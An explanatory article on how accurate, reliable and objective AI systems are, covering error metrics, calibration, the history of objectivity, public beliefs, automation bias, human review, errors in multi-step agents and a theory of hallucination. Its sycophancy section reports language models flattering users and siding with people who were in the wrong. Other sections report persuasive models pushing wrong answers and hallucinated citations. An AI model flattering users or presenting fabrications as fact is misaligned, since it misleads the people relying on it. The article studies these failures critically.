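# How accurate and objective AI systems are, and when to rely on their output

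## What accuracy, reliability and objectivity mean for a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that otherwise calls for human judgement, such as estimating whether a patient will fall ill, sorting loan applications or answering a legal question. Many people believe that these systems make fewer mistakes than the humans they assist or replace and, unlike humans, show no favouritism. Researchers in medicine, law, psychology and computer science have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether this is true, but the answer also depends partly on what the words mean. "Accurate", "reliable" and "objective" each have several meanings, and a system can do well by one while failing badly by another.

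### Predictive and generative systems

A predictive system assigns a case a score, a class or a probability. For example, a hospital program might use a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to estimate the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A generative system produces text, images or actions. A familiar example is a language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage and can therefore draft a letter or answer a question. Engineers call a generative system an agent when it can also use other software to search, send messages or change files.

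In practice, either kind is usually part of a larger system that includes other components and people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component has obviously broken. So it matters whether an accuracy figure describes the model alone or the whole system, including the people.

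### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a predictive system screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 10 of them have. Each patient belongs in one of the four cells of what statisticians call a confusion table.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 8 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 107 |
| System does not flag the patient | 2 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 893 |
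| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, 8 plus 891 out of 1,000, or 89.9%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 891 out of 990, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten flagged patients do not have it. This value is low because the disease has a low base rate, meaning that few of the people screened have it. If the disease were more common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a much higher positive predictive value.

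A system that never flags anybody would be right about all 990 healthy patients and wrong about the 10 sick ones. Its accuracy would be 99%, nine percentage points higher than that of the system in the table, but its sensitivity would be zero. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a claim of 99% accuracy without knowing the base rate.

Most predictive systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. A common summary of performance across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the share of non-cases flagged. It equals the probability that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine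 learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, advise scepticism about this measure. They draw curves for two systems with the same area, but if the user can tolerate false alarms on at most 10% of non-cases, one system finds up to 80% of the true cases and the other only 50%.

The AUROC also doesn't show whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities. That depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. Of the patients to whom a calibrated system gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the disease. A system that gives a 1% risk to each of the 1,000 patients described above is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate patients who have the disease from those who don't. Conversely, halving all of a calibrated system's scores makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the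 ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

### Reliability, and answers nobody can mark at a glance

Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how a system will perform on a particular run. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two language models can each answer 90% of test questions correctly but differ in reliability. Suppose one always fails on the same tenth of the questions, such as those about tax. Its users can learn to take tax questions elsewhere. The other fails at random on one in ten attempts at any question, so its chance of answering the same question correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The second model is much harder to work with because its users can't predict which answers will be wrong.

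Pan and colleagues argue that calling a system reliable requires a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence is no longer valid when the conditions change. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers built or tested a system on and the cases it is used on. For example, a sepsis program from a city hospital may be used in a rural one with older patients, different laboratory equipment and different record-keeping habits. The usual precaution is external validation, testing the system on people or places that played no part in building it. With generative systems, the supplier can cause the shift. Pan and colleagues consider a new model version or a reworded standing instruction reason enough to retest whatever it affects.

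Generative systems also make a characteristic error called hallucination, in which they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. A report that the consultancy Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court, both apparently generated by AI. Such errors are a problem because readers can't detect them from the prose alone. A system can instead abstain, which means declining to answer when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues sensibly count abstention as a success, but an ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for it.

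All these measures require a right answer. A narrow task, such as sorting X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", has one because its range of inputs is limited, the form of its output is fixed and the standard of correctness is settled. A checkable task has a result that someone can verify easily and conclusively, such as a formal proof that a computer can test line by line. Writing a strategy memo is neither narrow nor checkable, so a percentage for the accuracy of strategy memos deserves some suspicion.

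### Three meanings of "objective"

People who call a machine objective may mean that it applies the same rule to everyone, that its outputs agree with the facts, or that no value judgements about what matters or whose interests count have gone into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats freedom from personal bias, faithfulness to facts and freedom from values as separate ideals, each with its own difficulties.

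In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (1992) studied scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes from which anatomists or botanists learn what a liver or a leaf looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers drew typical or ideal specimens and regarded the judgement needed to choose them as central to their work. In the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists began to fear the influence of their own theories and tastes, and they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments to keep from interfering with the images. Daston and Galison call this new ideal mechanical objectivity. Machines appealed to scientists partly because they did not tire, but more because they had no theory to favour and could not exercise judgement, a quality Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

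Following a fixed procedure sometimes made scientists' images less accurate. In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, a later essay on algorithms, Galison describes microscopists who reproduced a yellow tinge at the edge of an image, although they knew it came from the lens, because correcting it would have meant intervening. Blurred photographs replaced drawings that students could learn from. From the 1930s, astronomers found that trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and consistently than any fixed procedure then available, and physicians found the same with brain-wave recordings. Software may well do such sorting better today, but scientists at the time had to choose between following the procedure and getting the picture right, and for decades many chose the procedure.

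The historian Theodore Porter attributes the preference for procedure to distrust. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* that people with secure authority can rely on their own judgement, while those whom outsiders suspect turn to rules and figures. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead and that investors needed an expert's interpretation. They largely lost the argument, because regulators wanted standard categories that left little room for discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, came under similar pressure. A 1936 law required it to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded the costs. Railways and power companies that disliked the projects attacked its calculations, so the Corps had to explain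 its methods in ever more detail.

Porter's best example is a dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build it, and a presidential directive said that the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control should decide. The agencies used different methods of calculation, got contradictory results, and fought openly for more than a decade. Following a rule gave each agency some defence against the charge of favouritism, but it could not show which result was right, and the choice of method was itself in dispute. Porter explicitly sets truth aside and treats "objective" as the opposite of "subjective". An official who defers to a computer's score today gets the same protection against the charge of favouritism, whether or not the score is any good.

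### Why the same rule for everyone is not enough

The system that never flags anyone applies one rule to all 1,000 patients, regardless of their accent, their clothes or the time of day. It fully meets the standard of mechanical objectivity but misses every sick person. Consistency ensures that similar cases get similar outputs, but not that the outputs are true. Even a system that closely matches its records may be matching a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as health spending for health need.

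An AI system also cannot be free of value judgements because setting its threshold for flagging a case requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. Hardt and Recht derive the rule that minimises the expected harm from errors. If correct decisions do no harm, the rule is to flag a case when the odds that it is a true one exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms should flag at odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait until 50%. No amount of patient data can determine that ratio. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in 1953 that no hypothesis is ever certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one has to weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be.

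The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good reply in 1956, which was that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. By the same reasoning, a machine could report a 4% chance of cancer and let the doctor and patient decide what to do. If the 4% is calibrated, it does seem to involve no judgment about how bad it is to miss a cancer. The philosopher Heather Douglas answers that value judgments enter earlier. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and somebody had to decide how to classify the doubtful ones before there was any probability to report. Machine-learning systems learn from samples classified in this way.

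Researchers disagree about how deeply values are built into algorithms. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that they are part of the very design of learning algorithms. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some of the arguments for that view are too quick, since designers often have purely factual reasons for preferring one method. But he agrees that designers can't avoid value judgements once they put a method into practice. A program that detects human shapes, for example, needs to be more accurate when it steers a car than when it switches on an office light. This narrower claim seems secure, and even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends algorithms, accepts it. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he grants that where error can't be eliminated, someone may have to decide whether wrongly including people is worse than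 wrongly leaving them out.

Generative systems do not automatically apply even a fixed rule uniformly, since their output can vary from one run to the next, but some legal experiments have found them strikingly consistent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal, varying how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students had responded in much the same way, whereas sympathy influenced professional judges. In a further experiment, on which country's or state's law governs a dispute, AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges varied and sometimes erred, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in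 April 2026. Posner was not sure that this counted in the models' favor, and asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges. The war crimes experiment does not settle whether the model did better or worse than the judges, because that depends on whether sympathy is a bias or a part of justice.

### The two claims

The case for machines rests on a long record of formulas predicting better than experts. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, argues that in a wide range of settings algorithms are likely to improve accuracy because they reduce both bias and noise. Systematic bias is error or different treatment that runs consistently in one direction, for example against one group. Noise is unwanted variation, as when two judges set different bail for the same defendant. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, add that algorithms do not show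 such inconsistency and are often free of the cognitive biases that affect people, including experts.

Bias and noise need separate tests, because a machine can be more accurate than people but also more biased. Suppose a defendant's true risk of reoffending is 30%, and three judges estimate it at 10%, 30% and 50%. Their estimates average 30%, so they have no bias as a group, but their average error is about 13 points. A program that always answers 40% is off by only 10 points. It is more accurate on average than a judge picked at random and has no noise, but it overstates the risk of every such defendant.

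Sunstein (2022), who defends algorithms in *Governing by Algorithm?*, concedes that they can encode or perpetuate discrimination, but hopes that "properly constructed" ones can remove it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that a human decision-maker's motives are hard to examine, whereas an algorithm's makers must specify what it predicts and from which inputs. With suitable legal requirements, a court could therefore detect discrimination more easily. This argument is about detecting discrimination, so it would hold even for an algorithm that discriminated. By contrast, Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the reasoning that machines can decide better because people decide badly the "Awful Human Argument". They find it far too optimistic for decisions about human beings.

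The claim that an AI system is more accurate than people can be tested if it means that the system makes fewer or smaller errors than the people who would otherwise decide the same cases. The claim that it is more objective can be tested if it means that its errors and its treatment of people are less consistently skewed in one direction or against one group than theirs are.

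## What people believe about machine judgement

People sometimes assume that an answer is accurate and objective because a machine produced it, without checking how good that particular machine is. Researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. Surveys and experiments suggest that it is common, but they also find considerable distrust of machines, sometimes in the same people. What people say about a machine is also a poor guide to whether they follow its advice.

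### Credit for reason and impartiality

The clearest evidence for the stereotype is in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), a paper from University College Dublin. It describes three preregistered studies, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first, 100 people rated how either a typical person or an AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 ("feeling") to 9 ("reason"). AI averaged 8.35 and the typical person 4.33. That scale forced participants to trade one quality against the other, so in the second study 101 people rated reason and feeling separately. They rated AI 5.78 points higher on reason than on feeling, and a typical person 1.68 points higher on feeling than on reason.

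The third study tested whether the belief affects behaviour. Its 626 participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Every participant received the same low offer, 10 cents out of a dollar, supposedly from either another person or an AI. When they thought an AI had made the offer, 49.2% accepted it, compared with 37.5% when they thought a person had. The researchers think people become more calculating when they expect their opponent to be rational, but acknowledge that people may instead feel less need to punish a machine for being unfair. Participants described their opponent's style only after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

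The quality participants saw in AI is closest to mechanical objectivity, which does not guarantee a correct answer, so these findings do not show that people think AI is usually right. Their belief that AI has this quality seems weaker in concrete cases, since the ultimatum players rated the AI they had just dealt with only 1.27 points higher on reason than on feeling.

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested the machine heuristic by showing 233 people a tweet containing an accurate or inaccurate claim, from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the heuristic rated the source as more credible, objective and accurate, and less biased. But the AI label made no significant difference in the full sample. A difference appeared only among the strongest believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. They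 suggest that people still notice whether a source is human but no longer let it change their ratings. Another possibility is that people who think well of machines also rate most other things generously.

Opinions about AI's fairness also depend on what people compare it with. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and his colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people in eight European countries about applying for a public-sector job. They asked respondents, in random order, how likely they thought an AI system and human recruiters were to discriminate against them. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people asked about AI first worried more about human recruiters, while people asked about human recruiters first worried less about AI. The university gives no figures for either shift.

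Respondents in both groups knew equally little about the AI system. In the University of Exeter's account of the survey, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. The survey suggests that this tactic, another instance of the "Awful Human Argument", would be effective.

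### How credit and distrust coexist

Other studies find that people distrust machines, especially in law and ethics. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which Germans assessed 71 uses of AI and saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), co-authored by a Google DeepMind researcher, provides experimental evidence that people distrust machine judgement. The researchers collected answers to 60 dilemmas from people and from two models of the GPT-3.5 family, which is now very old. Some dilemmas had no moral stakes, while others were as hard as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. New participants read the answers and the reasons given for them, guessed whether a person or AI had written each, and said whether they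 agreed. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. On average they agreed more with answers they believed to be human, whoever had written them. In the hardest moral dilemmas, however, they agreed more with the answers that AI had actually written.

Garcia and colleagues call the first result an anti-AI bias, and it may be one. But the participants guessed the source of each answer, so some may have attributed an answer to a machine because they disliked it. Assigning the labels at random would separate the two explanations. The second result fits an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, in which people who did not know a machine was involved rated GPT-4's moral answers as fairer, more rational and more trustworthy than students' answers.

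Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment in which 291 US residents saw news headlines in simulated social media posts, each labelled as checked by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Participants trusted the two about equally. They assumed that AI was objective and accurate but distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and the two attitudes cancelled out. Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, thinks this is why studies that measure only whether people trust AI or human fact-checkers more get inconsistent results.

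This explanation is convincing because the two attitudes are nearly the same belief. A decision-maker without feelings has no favourites, but it may also have no sense of what a case means to the people in it. Which of these matters more depends on the task. Participants in the Penn State study preferred AI for spotting suspicious wording and humans for piecing together evidence from several sources. If the explanation is right, a person could rate AI 9 for reason in the Dublin study and still not want it to decide a court case.

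### Flattery taken for objectivity

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users excessively, suggest that people often can't recognise a lack of objectivity, which makes their ratings of objectivity less useful. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

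Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had merely echoed the participants' views.

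In one of the experiments, participants read identical replies but believed that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the supposed human more and rated its advice more highly, yet the flattery swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Flattery had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. All three experiments compared affirmation only with criticism, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

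Flattery is hard to spot partly because it can sound impartial. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) gives an example from the research, in which a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about topics such as gun control. They saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. If people judge bias this way, a survey that asks how objective they find their chatbot partly measures how often it agrees with them.

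### Whether people catch a machine's errors

How much people say they trust an AI is a poor predictor of how much it influences them, so researchers also measure what people do with wrong advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked students 30 hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested whether students still listened to it.

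Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, they adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among students who did not get this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four straight errors made almost no difference. These conversations were about the questions on which students were least sure of themselves. In a further experiment, the last conversation was about the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. After being wrong four times in a row, the model still persuaded 48% of students without feedback to abandon the right answer, compared with 21% of those with feedback.

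The machine heuristic probably explains little of this. When students in the further experiment saw only a one-line message giving the AI assistant's wrong answer, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In a fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with a language model 83% of the time and with a human in the same role 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI, but its messages were also about four times as long as the humans'. Fluent argument seems to have persuaded people more than the reputation of machines did. These experiments were a harsher test than ordinary use, because the model was trying to persuade people and some versions of it were always wrong. But the lack of feedback is quite realistic, since people mostly ask about things they don't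 already know.

Bad advice can also make people surer of themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people with no assistant, but consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when the advice was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect held even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. The advice therefore discouraged people from abstaining when abstaining would have helped.

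Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't show how often a real product misleads radiologists.

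*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but not those of specialists. But the people who gain most from correct advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools say they reject no applicant without human review. It also describes an experiment that tested such review by asking participants to choose between equally qualified men of different races. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the researchers gave them severely racially biased AI recommendations,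 they picked the recommended candidates about 90% of the time.

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment. Under its oversight rules, human overseers should "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since the always-wrong model in Jones and colleagues' first experiment persuaded most participants even though they had been told that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

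Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have scored at least 11 percentage points higher by always accepting the AI's advice. They could partly tell good advice from bad, since they were more likely to override advice when it was wrong. But the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so most of their overrides rejected correct advice. The same base-rate problem occurs in disease screening, where most positive results can be false if the disease is rare.

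If all errors are equally bad, human review helps only when the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. That is, *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors. If the system is wrong 25% of the time, review raises accuracy as long as the reviewer spoils less than about 13% of the right outputs. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.4%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling a more accurate system.

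Reviewers never see some of the errors an AI system makes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If the screening program described earlier flags 107 patients and a doctor reviews only those, the doctor never sees the two sick patients the program missed.

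Showing reviewers more information does not reliably help them judge AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces changed how often people accepted the advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

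Changing the reviewer's task seems more promising. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on AI when the design makes them think before accepting its answer, though they like such designs less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance.

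The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback would help too. An organisation could provide it by mixing in cases whose correct answers it already knows and telling reviewers how they did. This should be possible for mammograms, where later tests often show whether the patient had cancer. It is much harder in hiring, where nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

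## What can be proved about machine errors

Only measurement can show how good a particular machine or reviewer is, but some facts about errors follow from probability theory and hold for any system that meets certain assumptions. The mathematics is mostly simple, and the assumptions deserve more attention because applying a correct theorem where they don't hold can lead to false conclusions.

### Base rates and false alarms

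The screening program described earlier had a positive predictive value of about 7.5%, and a much better program can do almost as badly. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Of all the people screened, a share *s* × *b* are true positives and a share (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*) are false positives. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives a form of Bayes' rule:

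positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

The table applies the rule to 100,000 people and a program with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Unflagged people who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 in 98,902 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% | 1 in 9,802 |
| 1 in 5 | 19,800 | 800 | 96% | 1 in 397 |

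When a condition is rare, a test that flags 99% of sick people and 1% of healthy people produces more false alarms than correct flags, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. As the condition becomes more common, positive results become much more reliable and negative results less so.

The calculation is quicker with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by *s*/(1 − *c*), which here is 99. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 10, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 25 to 1. A flag from a second, equally accurate test whose errors were independent of the first test's would multiply the odds by 99 again, raising the probability in the first case from 9% to about 91%. Running the same program again on the same blood sample would not have this effect, because it would probably repeat any mistake.

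This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that people who visit a family doctor are typically less sick than hospital patients and tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Early disease is often harder to detect, so when a program moves from a hospital to a family practice, its sensitivity may fall along with the base rate.

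A program with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the program narrows 100,000 people down to 1,098 and misses only one true case in 100. That is worthwhile if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is surgery. Alarms such as sepsis alerts also interrupt busy staff. Differences in base rates also limit fairness. If a program has equal sensitivity and specificity for two groups with different base rates, its positive predictive values for them will differ, so it can't be equal on all three measures.

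### Errors over many steps

An agent that plans a trip or repairs software works through many steps, and one mistake may ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* steps succeed is *p*ᴺ. With 99% success per step, that chance drops below half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100. With 99.9% success per step, it is still about 90% at 100 steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that this law requires steps to fail independently and the final answer to be right only if every step is right.

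If step failures are not independent, the share of flawless runs can be very different. Suppose that 1% of all steps fail across many 100-step runs. If all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs, the other 99% are flawless, but if every run contains exactly one failure, no run is flawless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula as only a baseline.

The philosopher Toby Ord once suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate, so that an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now thinks the failure rate probably falls during a task. Agents would then do better on long tasks than the constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones. The failure rate can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry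 no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk of failure at each step. The average risk starts at 1%, but 57% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with 37% if the risk stayed at 1%. By then the average risk is about 0.2%, because most of the surviving runs are on risk-free tasks.

Within a single run, though, one mistake may well lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes, and many never recovered from the first one. Much of the evidence that one error causes others is observational, and harder tasks may explain some of the pattern.

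In theory, an agent completes many more long runs if it can fix its own errors. Suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. If the agent never notices its errors, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 50% chance per step of finding and fixing an error, about 77% do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a similar model and also concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate.

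External checks also help, and their placement matters. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a perfect check makes it redo all the work since the last check whenever it finds an error. With a single check at the end, the agent needs 273 steps on average to produce 100 correct ones, because it usually has to start again. With a check after every 10 steps, it needs about 111. If a check after each step catches only 90% of errors and the agent corrects those, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a flawless 100-step run rises to about 90%.

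Another method is to run the model several times on each step and accept an answer once it leads by *k* votes. With two possible answers and independent votes, the right one wins with probability 1/[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]. For *p* = 99%, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about 1 in 10,000 per step, which makes a flawless run of 100 steps about 99% likely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this kind of voting to complete a million-step task without an error, and calculated that the method can work even when the model gets nearly one step in ten wrong.

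However, voting amplifies whatever answer the model usually gives. *LEAD* (2026) found it effective on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where all steps are about equally easy for a model, but not on Checkers Jumping, where a few steps are much harder than the rest. If a model gets a hard step right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of eight votes reduces its chance of choosing the right answer to about 4%. The million-step result therefore doesn't carry over to work in which the model has a settled misconception.

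### Why language models make things up

The most discussed theory of hallucination comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by three OpenAI researchers and one at Georgia Tech. The paper gives one explanation for why false statements arise and another for why later training fails to remove them.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to assign probabilities to text so that likely passages get high ones. Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the source of the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. To use a model as a quiz-taker, count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors. The theorem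 is then:

share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × (share of quiz answers that are wrong) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output scores above the threshold and how often real text does.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the quiz, in which each error accounts for 1/(2*E*) of the questions. If the model accepts an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1/*E*, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the quiz contains it. The model can also reject valid statements by giving them too little probability. But a calibrated model must still produce low-probability text as often as such text really occurs. Each valid statement in that output has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so valid statements can contribute at most *V*/*E* to it,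 and the rest must be errors.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. A model that got 10% of the quiz wrong, with a *δ* of 1%, would give wrong answers at least 18% of the time.

A model gets less of the quiz wrong when the subject has a pattern. Spelling has one, so a model can recognise valid spellings it has never seen, but birthdays have none. To estimate how many birthdays a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The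 full theorem subtracts several terms from this figure, one of which is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is therefore under 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes the result stronger, since errors in real text would presumably lead models to make more mistakes. They also assume that each fact is random and independent of the others. The result is uninformative about facts that appear often, such as capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain invented references very well, because most publications appear in many places. In a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks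 may just be a poor way to store titles.

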